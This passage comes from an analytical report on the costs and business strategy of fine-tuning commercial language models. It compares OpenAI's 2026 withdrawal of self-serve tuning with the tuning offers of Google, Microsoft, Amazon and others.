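million tokens an hour, where s is the share of tokens that are input. Microsoft published its own answer in July 2024, when it cut the hosting fee for a tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo from $3.00 to $1.70 an hour and charged the standard price for tokens. With eight input tokens for every output token, hosting became cheaper above about 700,000 tokens an hour, as AliciaFrame (2024) explained in *Save Big on Hosting Your Fine-Tuned Models on Azure OpenAI Service*.

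For GPT-4.1 at OpenAI's November 2026 prices, the premium is $1 on input and $4 on output. Assume that Microsoft's hosting still costs $1.70 an hour, the rate the forum customer paid in January 2025, and that tuned tokens still cost the standard price. Then

N = 1.70 ÷ (8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 4) = 1.275

or about 1.3 million tokens an hour. At a hosting fee of $3, the figure would be 2.25 million. For GPT-4.1 mini, whose premium is smaller in dollars, it is about 3.2 million even at $1.70.

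The insurer uses about 9,400 tokens an hour. Hosting a tuned model all year would cost it almost $15,000, to avoid a price premium of $88. It could reduce the bill by deploying the model for a few hours a week and sorting claims in bulk, since the fee applies only while the model is deployed, but then a customer with a burst pipe might wait days. The insurer would need around 34 million claims a year to justify round-the-clock hosting.

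As OpenAI's per-token premium fell, customers needed more traffic to justify paying for hosting, so paying per token became the better deal for more of them. But these customers are also the least able to fill a batch. A provider that charges them only per token must absorb the cost of keeping their models ready, while one that charges for hosting passes that cost on and loses most of them. New customers can no longer choose OpenAI's per-token pricing because it has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users. Small customers lose the most from this, since hosting costs them far more than the premium did.

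### Support and old base models

An hour of a support engineer's time can easily cost more than the $88 annual premium the insurer pays, and tuning gives customers many reasons to ask for help. Townsend describes training runs in which test scores rose while the model's answers got worse. He attributes most of the cost to the repeated cycle of preparing data, training and testing, rather than to the computing for any one run. A customer stuck in that cycle may blame the provider's service, whatever the real cause.

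Fine-tuning a stronger base model can take more work. In November 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 needed more work than GPT-3.5 before tuning produced a meaningful improvement. For customers with billions of tokens of their own data, it started a "very limited (and expensive)" Custom Models programme, in which its researchers would adapt every stage of training. The scarce resource was researchers' time, since working on one customer's model left them less time to develop the next model for everyone.

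When a provider retires a base model, customers who fine-tuned it have to train again. *Understand ongoing non-infrastructure costs of AI agents*, a Microsoft training module, warns that frequent retraining can add up to a high cost for very small gains.

If the provider keeps the old model running instead, its cost per token rises because ordinary customers move to newer models and the remaining tuned customers fill smaller batches. In the example above, when the batch shrinks from 32 requests to 4, the cost rises from 13 cents per million tokens to just over a dollar. OpenAI's November 2026 price list marks GPT-4.1 as deprecated, yet a tuned GPT-4.1 still costs $3 and $12. Rising costs at a fixed price give the provider a good reason to set a shutdown date.

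### Chips that could earn more elsewhere

The provider's largest cost may be the opportunity cost of its chips. When AI chips are scarce, a chip that trains or serves a custom model can't be used to serve the standard model. Suppose a chip costs $3 an hour to run and brings in $10 an hour serving full batches of requests on the standard model. A tuned model that brings in $6 an hour on the same chip makes a $3 profit, but the provider still earns $4 an hour less than it could have. A provider can therefore have reason to close a fine-tuning service even when it is profitable.

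By this measure, even $100 an hour for reinforcement fine-tuning could be too little. OpenAI doesn't publish how many chips a job uses. If a job uses eight, the $80 OpenAI earns per hour of machine use comes to $10 per chip, the same as for the standard model in this example. If it uses sixteen, OpenAI earns $5 per chip, half as much as it would from the standard model.

Prices that depend on waiting time give some idea of what scarce capacity is worth. OpenAI takes 40% off the standard token price of GPT-6.2 Astra for eligible background requests that can wait up to eight hours, and charges three times the standard price for its fastest service, rising to six times in March 2027. Microsoft's Developer Training tier similarly costs half as much as ordinary training, but Microsoft can interrupt the job when it needs the chips elsewhere and resume it later (AliciaFrame, 2025, *Fine-tuning at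 Ignite 2025*). In April 2026, Microsoft added o4-mini to its cheaper Global Training, which customers can start from more than a dozen regions (Microsoft, 2026).

A provider can run training jobs in quiet hours, when the chips would otherwise be idle, because customers can usually wait overnight for the result. Serving the tuned model is much harder to postpone, since the insurer's customers send their claims during the day, when other demand for the chips is also high. Tinker reduces the problem by moving capacity between base models as demand changes, which works best when many customers share each base model.

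The opportunity cost therefore differs widely between providers that own the same chips. A company with spare capacity gives up almost nothing by selling it for fine-tuning, even at a low price. A lab whose newest model could fill all its chips gives up the sales that model would have made on any chips used for fine-tuning. Offering customers their own version of an older model becomes more expensive as the newest one grows more popular.

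## Why did OpenAI withdraw fine-tuning, and what do Anthropic and Google allow?

By May 2026, every OpenAI model that the public could fine-tune was at least a year old. OpenAI had released GPT-5 the previous August and several newer models since, but had not opened any of them to public fine-tuning. On 7 May it began closing its fine-tuning service. Anthropic's only tunable model had closed to new training jobs two months earlier. Google, by contrast, began opening its Gemini 3 models to fine-tuning on 20 May.

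### OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to self-serve fine-tuning in August 2023. The job site Indeed fine-tuned the model to explain to job seekers why a vacancy might suit them. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), this let Indeed shorten its prompts by 80%, and the lower cost and shorter delay helped it grow from fewer than a million messages a month to about 20 million.

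Customers who wanted more customization could work with OpenAI's staff through the Custom Models programme. In April 2024 OpenAI added a lighter version, assisted fine-tuning, in which its engineers used settings and methods that the self-serve platform didn't offer. SK Telecom, a Korean phone company, used it to adapt GPT-4 to customer service. Within weeks, the model was 33% better at recognizing what a caller wanted, and its satisfaction score rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5. For the legal AI company Harvey, OpenAI changed every step of the training process and added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens to teach the model case law. Lawyers preferred the result to ordinary GPT-4 97% of the time. These are OpenAI's figures for its own service, and both comparisons are with GPT-4, which it has since retired.

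In the same announcement, OpenAI predicted that the vast majority of organizations would eventually have customized models. On 8 May 2026, it added a note to the top of that page saying it was winding down the fine-tuning platform.

In between, OpenAI made GPT-4o available for fine-tuning and added several methods, including reinforcement fine-tuning. The table lists the models and methods in OpenAI's developer guide *Model optimization*, with the shutdown dates OpenAI has set for the fine-tuned versions.

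| Base model | What customers could train it on | Tuned versions shut down |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Example answers, or pairs of better and worse answers | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Example answers, or pairs of better and worse answers | 23 October 2026 |
| GPT-4o | Images with example answers | 14 January 2027 |
| o4-mini | Graded attempts (reinforcement fine-tuning) | 23 October 2026 |

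### The last tuned models may work for eight days

OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it barred organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it barred those that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027.

OpenAI promised that tuned models would keep working until it retired their base models. In May, GPT-4.1 had no retirement date. In a forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asked whether the money spent on a tuned GPT-4.1 mini would be wasted, and another developer replied that OpenAI would probably give six months' notice. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. But on 14 October OpenAI gave three months' notice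 that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions would shut down on 14 January 2027. It cited no safety or compliance concern in the timetable.

A customer that starts a training job on the last permitted day will therefore get a model that works for eight days at most. The insurer from the earlier examples would sort about 4,400 claims in that time. Even if the new version brought the full accuracy gain assumed earlier, worth $80,000 a year, the insurer would gain only about $1,750 in eight days. That would cover the training fee but probably not the staff time needed to prepare the data and check the result. OpenAI's sales team can sometimes arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, but this is more likely to help a large customer than a small one.

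Reinforcement fine-tuning ended even sooner because its only base model, o4-mini, was due to shut down on 23 October, almost eleven weeks before the official end of new training jobs.

### Anthropic's single tunable model

Anthropic has let customers fine-tune one model, Claude 3 Haiku, and only through Amazon. A preview opened on 10 July 2024 to customers who requested access. General release followed on 1 November, when AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. The service ran in one Amazon region, Oregon, and trained a private copy of the model for each customer.

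SK Telecom used this service too. Anthropic quotes an SK Telecom executive as saying that positive feedback on its agents' responses rose by 73%. By then the company had customized both GPT-4 and Claude, so tuning a model had evidently not tied it to one supplier.

In the summer of 2026, AWS still listed Claude 3 Haiku as the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune, but they could no longer start new fine-tuning jobs on it. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* says that customers cannot start such jobs on a model with "legacy" status, which Claude 3 Haiku received in Oregon on 10 March 2026. Customers could keep using the versions they had already tuned until 10 September, when the model shut down there. Fine-tuning of Claude thus ended through Amazon's ordinary schedule for retiring models. Anthropic had released many stronger models by then, but none had replaced Haiku on the list.

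### What Google lets customers tune

In April 2026 Google's customers seemed to face the same problem, because they could tune Gemini 2.5 models but none of the newer Gemini 3 models. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one developer was running a commercial service on tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model due to shut down on 17 June. Another customer in the same position, replying to Austin in *Request*, expected to have to move to a different platform.

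Google then opened four Gemini 3 models to supervised fine-tuning within six months in 2026. The dates below come from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

| Model | Preview of tuning | General availability of tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 20 May | 19 October |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22 June | 19 October |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | none listed | 19 October |
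| Gemini 3.8 Flash | none listed | 20 November |

Customers can also use reinforcement fine-tuning on Gemini 3.5 Flash, which has been in preview since 15 June. They can write the reward function in Python or have another model grade the answers. Since September, they have been able to test the reward function on sample prompts before paying for a full training job. For some Gemini models, Google also offers preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

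All four models in the table belong to the Flash family, Google's smaller and faster models. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and the release notes contain no entry for tuning any of them. Customers who had tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro still have no tunable Pro model to move to. But Google is opening new Flash models to tuning faster than before. Tuning became generally available five months after the model's release for Gemini 3.5 Flash and eleven weeks after for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

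Google recovers some of the extra cost through its prices. A tuned Gemini 3 model uses up a customer's reserved capacity faster than the standard one. OpenAI also charged a premium, so it could bill tuning customers for the upkeep of their models, but it still chose to close the service.

### OpenAI's own explanation

OpenAI explained its decision in an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026). It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, and that "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". As a result, it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. Only a year earlier, OpenAI's guide to AI for businesses had recommended fine-tuning, comparing an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

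The point about instructions is plausible, because many customers tuned early models to get a consistent format or tone, and newer models can often do that from a written description. It would also explain why Anthropic saw little need to replace Claude 3 Haiku.

The point about cost is weaker. At GPT-4.1's prices, the insurer's first-year bill would be almost two-thirds lower with tuning than with its page of instructions. Prompting may still be cheaper once the insurer counts the staff time that tuning takes. But OpenAI's guide still lists shorter prompts as a benefit of fine-tuning, along with being able to train a small, fast model for a task where a larger one would cost too much.

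OpenAI caused some of the fall in demand for fine-tuning. In early 2026, a customer could either write instructions for GPT-5.5 or tune GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Many would choose GPT-5.5 simply because it was the better model. Their choice is weak evidence of how many would have paid to tune GPT-5.5, or a small model from the same generation, because OpenAI never publicly offered tuning for either.

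Some customers clearly did want fine-tuning. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one developer used a tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters and found that instructions and retrieval could not keep a character's personality consistent. In *Allowlist request*, a Google customer was building a tool for live interviews and had run out of ways to improve Flash-Lite through prompts. The tool needed quick replies, so a larger model that followed instructions better might have been too slow. We can't tell from forum posts how many such customers there are, but Google evidently thought there were enough to justify four more tunable models.

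Sawers reports that Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, thinks the market has split. In Voss's view, a few companies, such as Cursor, train models more than ever, while everyone else works on the "harness", meaning the prompts, tools, tests and feedback around a model. This fits what is known about demand better than a general decline does. A self-serve service for closed models suits neither group, since it gives a company like Cursor too little control and requires too much work from most others.

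### What else could explain the withdrawal?

OpenAI gives low use as one reason for withdrawing fine-tuning, but it has published no recent figures. Its claim that thousands of organizations had trained models dates from April 2024. The order in which OpenAI closed access suggests that many accounts were inactive, because a rule about 60 days without use would otherwise have been pointless. But low use can't explain the withdrawal by itself, because Google seems to have kept investing in a service with no more customers than OpenAI's. Google Cloud's documentation refers to "hundreds of organizations" tuning Gemini, though the two companies' counts come from different times.

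Some outsiders suspected that the real reason was money or computing capacity. One customer, in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that OpenAI wanted to save money. A developer in the other forum thread expected no fine-tuning until Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, gave it spare chips. OpenAI also cut back other products that used a lot of chips, as would be expected if chips were the problem. In March 2026 it announced that it would end its video-generation service for developers without replacing it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, reported that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to that plan because demand for GPT-6 Astra was straining its systems, even though its computing capacity had grown 9.5-fold since 2023.

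That pause came four months after the fine-tuning announcement, so it shows that chips were scarce in 2026 but not that scarcity caused the withdrawal. Scarcity also fits badly with the order of the closure, because OpenAI first shut out the customers who used fine-tuning least, which would have freed very few chips, and let the active ones continue for eight months. A company desperate for capacity could have raised the price of training or restricted it to quiet hours. The forum developer's guess can be tested later, because if chips were the main obstacle, OpenAI should reopen fine-tuning once it has enough of them.

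There is better evidence that OpenAI wanted to maintain fewer versions of its models. On 22 April 2026, two weeks before the fine-tuning notice, it announced that it would retire a large group of older models, saying this would improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. On 3 June it announced that it would end three more developer products: a service for testing models, a tool for building agents, and a store of reusable prompts. It told customers to move their stored prompts into their own software and their tests to a separate tool, Promptfoo. All of these changes reduce the customer-specific material that OpenAI has to maintain. Tuned weights are a similar burden, but customers can't move them elsewhere.

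The January dates fit this explanation especially well. To keep offering fine-tuning, OpenAI would have had to keep running the last tunable models or make newer ones tunable, which takes testing and support. Simplicity matters less to Google, which already runs models from Anthropic, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek for its cloud customers alongside its own.

OpenAI has not mentioned safety as a reason for the withdrawal, and its actions suggest that safety was not the motive. It let existing customers keep training for eight months with no new checks, and it did not shut down the tuned models already in use. Safety concerns would be reasonable, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. They might better explain why OpenAI never opened GPT-5 to the public for tuning, since a more capable model can do more harm if its refusals fail. But this is only a guess, and Google judged the risk acceptable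 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which it had released less than three months earlier.

A more cynical theory, that OpenAI wants customers to depend on its own tools for building agents, is a poor explanation for the withdrawal. Fine-tuning a closed model already ties customers to OpenAI more tightly than written instructions do, and closing the service gave its most committed tuning customers a reason to look at Google or at open-weight models. OpenAI also closed its prompt store, which made customers keep their prompts in their own code, where they can use them with a rival's model too. A wish for dependence may well influence which new products OpenAI builds.

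OpenAI most likely withdrew fine-tuning because it wanted to retire an old generation of models and did not think fine-tuning earned enough to justify offering it on newer ones. Scarce chips would have made that decision easier, as would better general models, which many customers could use without tuning. Rinat Abdullin, founder of the AI consultancy BitGN, similarly wrote that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and time-consuming for both sellers and users. Microsoft still tunes OpenAI models for some of its own customers, so the decision reflected OpenAI's particular business rather than a technical obstacle.

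### What the labs sell instead

The simplest substitute for fine-tuning is a longer set of instructions. Gemini 4 models accept about a million tokens, enough for roughly 2,500 of the insurer's 5,000 old claims with their correct answers. Sending all of those with every new claim would cost about $2 a claim at $2 per million tokens, the standard price of GPT-4.1. That is more than $400,000 a year before any discount for repeated text. It would be much cheaper to search the old claims for the ten most similar to the new one and send only those, which would add about 4,100 tokens to each request and $1,640 a year. The insurer would still pay several times what tuning costs, but it could correct a wrong example immediately and use the same examples with any supplier's model.

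Providers also reduce the cost of long instructions through caching, which means keeping the processed form of repeated text for reuse. The newest Gemini 4 models do this automatically when requests begin with the same 4,096 tokens or more. The insurer's 2,500-token page would be too short to qualify, so adding more worked examples to it might lower the bill. From 12 January 2027 Google will charge 1.25 times the normal input price to store text in the cache, and more to keep it there longer, which favours customers with steady traffic.

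For more complicated work, the labs sell agents and tools to support them. Google's platform includes a memory service that stores facts from earlier conversations, a registry of "skills" that agents can load when a task needs them, and a system that checks an agent's actions against rules written in plain English. An insurer could write a rule that no agent may approve a payment above a certain amount. The system can block a forbidden payment before it happens, if it interprets the rule correctly, whereas fine-tuning could only make the payment less likely.

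Google has used the same approach to build a specialist product. CodeMender, its agent for finding and fixing software security flaws, combines a general Gemini model with prompts, skills and control software written by Google DeepMind. Customers can switch it from one Gemini model to another with a single setting, which would be impossible if its expertise were in the model's weights. But Google has also trained a version of Gemini 3.8 Flash for cybersecurity, which it offers only to approved customers. Google evidently still sees some value in changing weights for a specialized field, at least when it does the training itself.

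Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets approved organizations that do defensive security work use certain Claude models with some of the usual restrictions lifted. The model behaves differently without the customer training it, and Anthropic decides which behaviour changes and who gets access.

OpenAI has been building products for particular industries. On the day it paused the $200 subscriptions, it launched a service for building agents, a data-analysis agent and a version of ChatGPT for financial companies, according to the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi (2026). The financial version uses paid data from suppliers such as PitchBook and LSEG News, which OpenAI indexes and stores on its own systems. Users can trace each number the model produces back to the original table or footnote. They can't reliably do this with a tuned model, because training mixes facts into the weights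 without recording their sources. A bank that builds its analysis around this service may also find it harder to leave OpenAI than one that only sends prompts to a model.

The most expensive substitute for fine-tuning is help from the labs' own engineers. SK Telecom and Harvey got this help in 2024 as part of having a model trained, but much of the work OpenAI described, such as preparing data and designing tests, is just as useful to a customer that doesn't change the model's weights. OpenAI's closure notice covers only self-serve fine-tuning, so the company could still train models for a few selected customers, as it did for Harvey. Those customers would need to be valuable enough to justify its researchers' time, and the insurer, which would spend a few hundred dollars a year, would not qualify.

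## Why do Microsoft, Amazon and smaller rivals offer more?

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on its own timetable, and during 2026 it kept tuning them for customers while OpenAI was closing its own tuning service. Microsoft also allowed much deeper changes to its own MAI models. Amazon lets customers start from a partly trained model. Both companies earn money from customization in ways that OpenAI and Anthropic can't, and both have had weaker general models to sell.

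### Microsoft's steps in 2026

In February, Microsoft advertised that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A post by davevoutila on the blog of Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, gave companies until 31 March to become tuning customers. Those that did could keep training until at least the end of September. Microsoft's claim was slightly premature, since OpenAI began closing its own service only in May and its guide still listed GPT-4o for training on images. Microsoft did have existing demand to serve, as it said hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through tuned versions of the two models.

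Microsoft's later retirement dates were probably worth more to customers than the extra months of training. Under its February schedule, customers could use tuned versions of GPT-4.1 for a year after training ended. A customer that trains on OpenAI's last permitted day can use the tuned model for only eight days. For the insurer, a year of better sorting is worth about $80,000, or about $65,000 after Microsoft's hosting fee.

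In May, Microsoft released reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5, which OpenAI had never opened to public tuning. Microsoft called the release "gated GA" (general availability), meaning the service was finished and supported, but customers needed approval to use it. Microsoft can presumably offer this because it holds a licence to OpenAI's technology. The two companies revised their contract in April, and the licence is no longer exclusive but runs until 2032, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*.

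On 2 June, Microsoft introduced Frontier Tuning, which trains Microsoft's MAI models on a customer's work. Microsoft had started late on building its own models. The Next Web's *Microsoft just shipped the clearest signal yet* explains that an earlier contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing frontier AI independently. Before 2026, Microsoft often built on other companies' work. For example, *Microsoft strikes out on its own* recounts that it distilled its Phi models from GPT-4 and GPT-5.

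Microsoft made the licensed weights available in November, along with a lighter option. Foundry customers can now apply reinforcement learning to supported models with their own data while Microsoft runs the computing, according to *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026). *Microsoft Ignite 2026 Keynote* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Microsoft also plans to offer companies MAI-Base-2, a model that had recently finished pretraining. If customers receive it without further training, they will decide far more about its behaviour than they could with a finished assistant.

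### How Frontier Tuning works

Frontier Tuning starts with a practice environment, a working imitation of part of the customer's business. In the insurer's environment, an agent might open an old claim, look up the policy in a copy of the claims database, choose a queue and draft a letter. The environment scores the attempt, as a grader does in other reinforcement fine-tuning. The tools are virtual, so no money is sent if an agent wrongly approves a payment.

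The customer supplies documents, procedures, terminology and records of how its staff and agents work. Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) promises that customers need no data science degree. In the private preview, though, Microsoft's own engineers could define the task, set the scoring criteria, run the training and deliver the agent. In July, Microsoft committed $2.5 billion to providing this kind of help by placing AI engineers with customers (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft is spending $2.5bn on deploying AI engineers to its customers*).

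Besides a tuned model, Frontier Tuning gives the customer skills, search components, rules for coordinating several models, and a harness that runs the finished agent. While the agent runs, the system can try several models from Microsoft and OpenAI before it returns an answer. Some of the agent's improvement may therefore come from extra attempts or better instructions rather than the new weights. Microsoft's human resources department says that Frontier Tuning raised successful task completion from 13% to 87%, but the company has not broken that gain down, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it required training.

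Microsoft keeps the tuned models and other outputs inside the customer's compliance boundary, the part of its systems where the customer's own security and privacy rules apply. Only people who were allowed to see the training data can use a model built from it. This rule is sensible because a model's weights mix together everything it was trained on, so a company can't block one user from one document, as it can in a search system. The rule also limits which data a company can usefully combine. If the insurer trained one model on both medical reports and fraud files, only staff cleared for both could use it.

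The customer decides what the model learns, what counts as good work and who may use the result. Microsoft supplies the base model and the training system. In its launch presentation, Microsoft nevertheless told customers, "Only you control the resulting model" (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, transcript, 2026).

### The figures for Excel, McKinsey and AT&T

When Microsoft launched Frontier Tuning, it said that an MAI model tuned for Excel was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on public and private tests and up to ten times more efficient. It also said that a model it tuned for the consulting firm McKinsey beat GPT-5.5 on quality at a tenth of the cost and had the highest win rate of the models compared.

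A footnote to the transcript shows that the saving for Excel was a projection. Microsoft compared output tokens per dollar, using the public price of OpenAI's models and an MAI price scaled to the size of the tuned model. Customers care about the cost of a finished task, which also depends on how many tokens the model uses. If the tuned model needed 2,500 tokens for a job that GPT-5.4 did in 1,000, the tenfold saving would shrink to fourfold.

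For McKinsey, Microsoft didn't give the win rate itself or the number of tasks. It also didn't say how much the tuning cost, which determines who should buy it. Suppose the project costs $500,000 and does cut running costs to a tenth. A company that spends $1 million a year on a general model saves $900,000 a year and recovers the cost in under seven months. A company that spends $50,000 a year needs about eleven years, and its base model will be obsolete long before then.

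Microsoft published more specific results with the licensed weights. According to Microsoft AI's *Don’t rent a generic model. Tune your own*, the phone company AT&T tuned a small model, MAI Code 2 Flash, for standard analysis of its 5G network. The tuned model beat GPT-6.1 Sol on tests kept out of its training data, at a fiftieth of the cost. AT&T uses the larger MAI Code 2 for more complex work, so the fiftyfold saving applies only to the standard analysis.

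Woven by Toyota, which develops software for automated driving, tuned the same small model to correct code that breaks MISRA, a safety standard for software in cars. It tested the model on cases where the general models it normally uses had produced a fix that a person had to rework. The tuned model's fix was ready to use in 44% of them. However, the test included only cases that the general models got wrong. If they had succeeded on 800 of 1,000 problems, the tuned model would solve 88 of the other 200. It would need to solve 712 of the 800 easier ones, or 89%, to match the general models overall.

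Optimizely, which sells software for testing websites, gave the most useful figures because they include a score from before tuning and a cost measure that accounts for failures. Tuning raised an MAI model's score on Optimizely's own test, Mark-Bench, from 66.1 to 83.6. The tuned model beat GPT-6.1 Sol at about a fifteenth of the cost per successful result. But Optimizely and Microsoft both had an interest in publishing a success, and Microsoft's product page doesn't include companies whose tuning failed.

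### Amazon's Nova Forge

Amazon launched Nova Forge in December 2025 for customers who want to change its Nova models more deeply than ordinary fine-tuning allows. They can start from checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at the end of pretraining and at later stages. Early checkpoints are easier to change because they have few of the established response patterns that further training has to overcome in a finished assistant.

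Customers can also mix their own data with data that Amazon selected for training Nova, which is meant to prevent the forgetting that hurt Thomson Reuters' coding score. In a simplified form, training minimizes

L = λ·L(customer) + (1 − λ)·L(general)

where λ is the share of the mixture that comes from the customer. If the insurer trained only on thirty years of loss adjusters' reports (λ = 1), nothing would stop the model from losing its ability to write code or follow instructions. At λ = 0.25, three-quarters of the training material would keep exercising those general abilities. The insurer would have to find a good value by experiment, since too little of its own data would teach the model too little about claims. A provider that lets customers tune only the finished model, without its own training data, makes them assemble the general part of the mixture themselves.

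CNBC reported at the launch that Nova Forge cost $100,000 a year. The insurer's total gain from tuning is about $81,000 a year, so the insurer would lose money even before paying for staff time. Reddit, an early customer, used the service to build a model for moderating posts, a task with enough volume to keep the fee per post low. The resulting model runs on Amazon's Bedrock service.

A year later, Amazon's main model announcement was Ergo, an open-weight model. It also announced a new system built on its Trainium chips, designed for cheaper inference, and tools for controlling what agents do. Herrera (2026), in *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*, quotes the analyst Jason Anderson, who thinks Amazon has decided to compete on cost and efficiency. Mike Gualtieri of Forrester thought Ergo kept Amazon in the market for models without putting it ahead of anyone.

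### Mistral and Cohere

Mistral, a French company, has offered customization at several levels. In June 2024 it released free code for training LoRA adapters on its open-weight models, started a paid fine-tuning service on its own platform, and offered selected customers custom training, which could include continued pretraining. Because many of Mistral's models are open-weight, a customer could start with the paid service and later do the fine-tuning itself.

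By contrast, Cohere, a Canadian company that sells mainly to businesses, retired fine-tuning through its website and programming interface in September 2025. Models that customers had already tuned there stopped working. Cohere has competed more on private deployment, where its models run on the customer's own servers or cloud account. A smaller company can thus give customers control over where a model runs and still decide that self-serve tuning isn't worth offering.

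### Selling control when the general model is weaker

A company with the second-best model can lower its price or offer something the leader doesn't. Amazon's AI chief, Peter DeSantis, admitted in June 2026 that the company's models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*). Microsoft was in a similar position. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged from published tests that Microsoft's first reasoning model was roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model from China.

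Tuning can close such a gap on a narrow task. On Optimizely's test, training improved the MAI model by 17.5 points, enough to pass GPT-6.1 Sol. The general gap had also narrowed by then. In November, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) put MAI Code 2 at 98% of Sol's coding quality for about 40% of the price. A customer with good data needs only a modest gain from tuning to make up the remaining 2%.

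But these comparisons are between a tuned Microsoft model and a rival's standard one. If OpenAI let Optimizely tune Sol on the same examples, Sol might move back ahead, leaving Microsoft with only its price advantage. Microsoft's argument for customization therefore became stronger when OpenAI withdrew from tuning. A leading provider worried about losing these customers could weaken that argument again by letting them tune its newer models.

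Companies with weaker models don't always offer more control, as Cohere's retreat shows. OpenAI led the field in 2023 and 2024, yet it built the best-known fine-tuning service in those years. The wish to make up for a weak model also can't explain why Microsoft kept offering fine-tuning for GPT-4o or began offering it for GPT-5, since neither was a weak model of Microsoft's own.

### Earning from the computing

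A cloud company gets paid when customers run a model on its machines, whoever made the model. Amazon sells models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral through Bedrock, and it has invested $33 billion in Anthropic while building rival models of its own. Microsoft added Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 to its catalogue in the same month it added GPT-5 tuning. It also built Decision-1.1, its model for sorting and routing tasks, on Google's open-weight Gemma 4.

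This motive fits Microsoft's tuning of OpenAI models much better. Under the revised contract, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue. HotHardware reports that OpenAI will pay Microsoft no more than $38 billion in total. Microsoft's income from OpenAI's direct sales is therefore limited, but it keeps all the income from the OpenAI models it sells on Azure. A customer that moves its tuned GPT-4.1 from OpenAI to Microsoft is now worth more to Microsoft than one that stays with OpenAI. Microsoft made the February offer before this change, so the new terms can explain only why it continued the offer.

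Computing costs also differ between companies. The Decoder's *Microsoft's open-weight AI push is so obviously an Azure play it hurts* points out that Microsoft has said a smaller MAI model can run on older Nvidia chips, the H100 and A100, which lowers Microsoft's costs. Chips too old for the newest large models have few better uses, so running a customer's private model on them probably costs Microsoft less in lost sales than it would cost OpenAI.

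A cloud company still needs the right to change the weights it hosts. Amazon could offer fine-tuning for only one small Claude model because Anthropic made no others available. Amazon therefore has a good reason to keep developing Nova even while it lags behind Claude, since it can give customers access to Nova at any stage of training. Microsoft has more freedom to change OpenAI's models, but its licence ends in 2032. It needs no one's permission to change its own MAI models.

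Among the largest sellers, Microsoft, Amazon and Google own big clouds and sell fine-tuning, while OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable cloud business and are ending fine-tuning or have let it lapse. Five companies are too few to prove that cloud ownership explains the difference. Microsoft's launch of its MAI models also fits this pattern badly. In June it made them available through outside hosts, including Fireworks and Baseten, and said developers could tune the weights there, in which case another company may earn the computing fee. Microsoft may have accepted this to win over developers who would otherwise never have tried a new and unproven model.

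### Keeping the customer in the cloud

Customization may also make a customer less likely to leave. The Stack's *Microsoft's new models give it a better moat* describes tuning as protection for both the customer, whose version improves on data that its competitors don't have, and Microsoft, which becomes less dependent on OpenAI. Yeung reports that Microsoft has roughly 450 million commercial seats for its office software, and that fewer than 7% of them have a paid subscription to its Copilot assistant. An agent trained on a company's own procedures would give the remaining customers a better reason to buy Copilot and keep using it.

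The places where a tuned model may run show how much freedom a customer gets in practice.

| Offer | Who can use it | Where the tuned model runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o tuning at Microsoft | Existing tuning customers | Microsoft Foundry |
| GPT-5 reinforcement fine-tuning at Microsoft | Approved customers | Microsoft Foundry |
| Frontier Tuning, June 2026 | Private preview customers | Inside the customer's compliance boundary |
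| MAI models through outside hosts | Customers of those hosts | The host's service |
| MAI Licensed Weights | Customers of Microsoft's Frontier Company | Azure only |
| Amazon Nova Forge | Paying customers | Amazon Bedrock |

The licensed weights allow the deepest changes to an MAI model, but they run only in Azure. If prices there rise, a customer's only leverage is the threat to start again with a different model. Microsoft may have a legitimate reason for the restriction, since weights that leave its cloud could be copied and the company would have trouble detecting it. The restriction also protects its income from computing.

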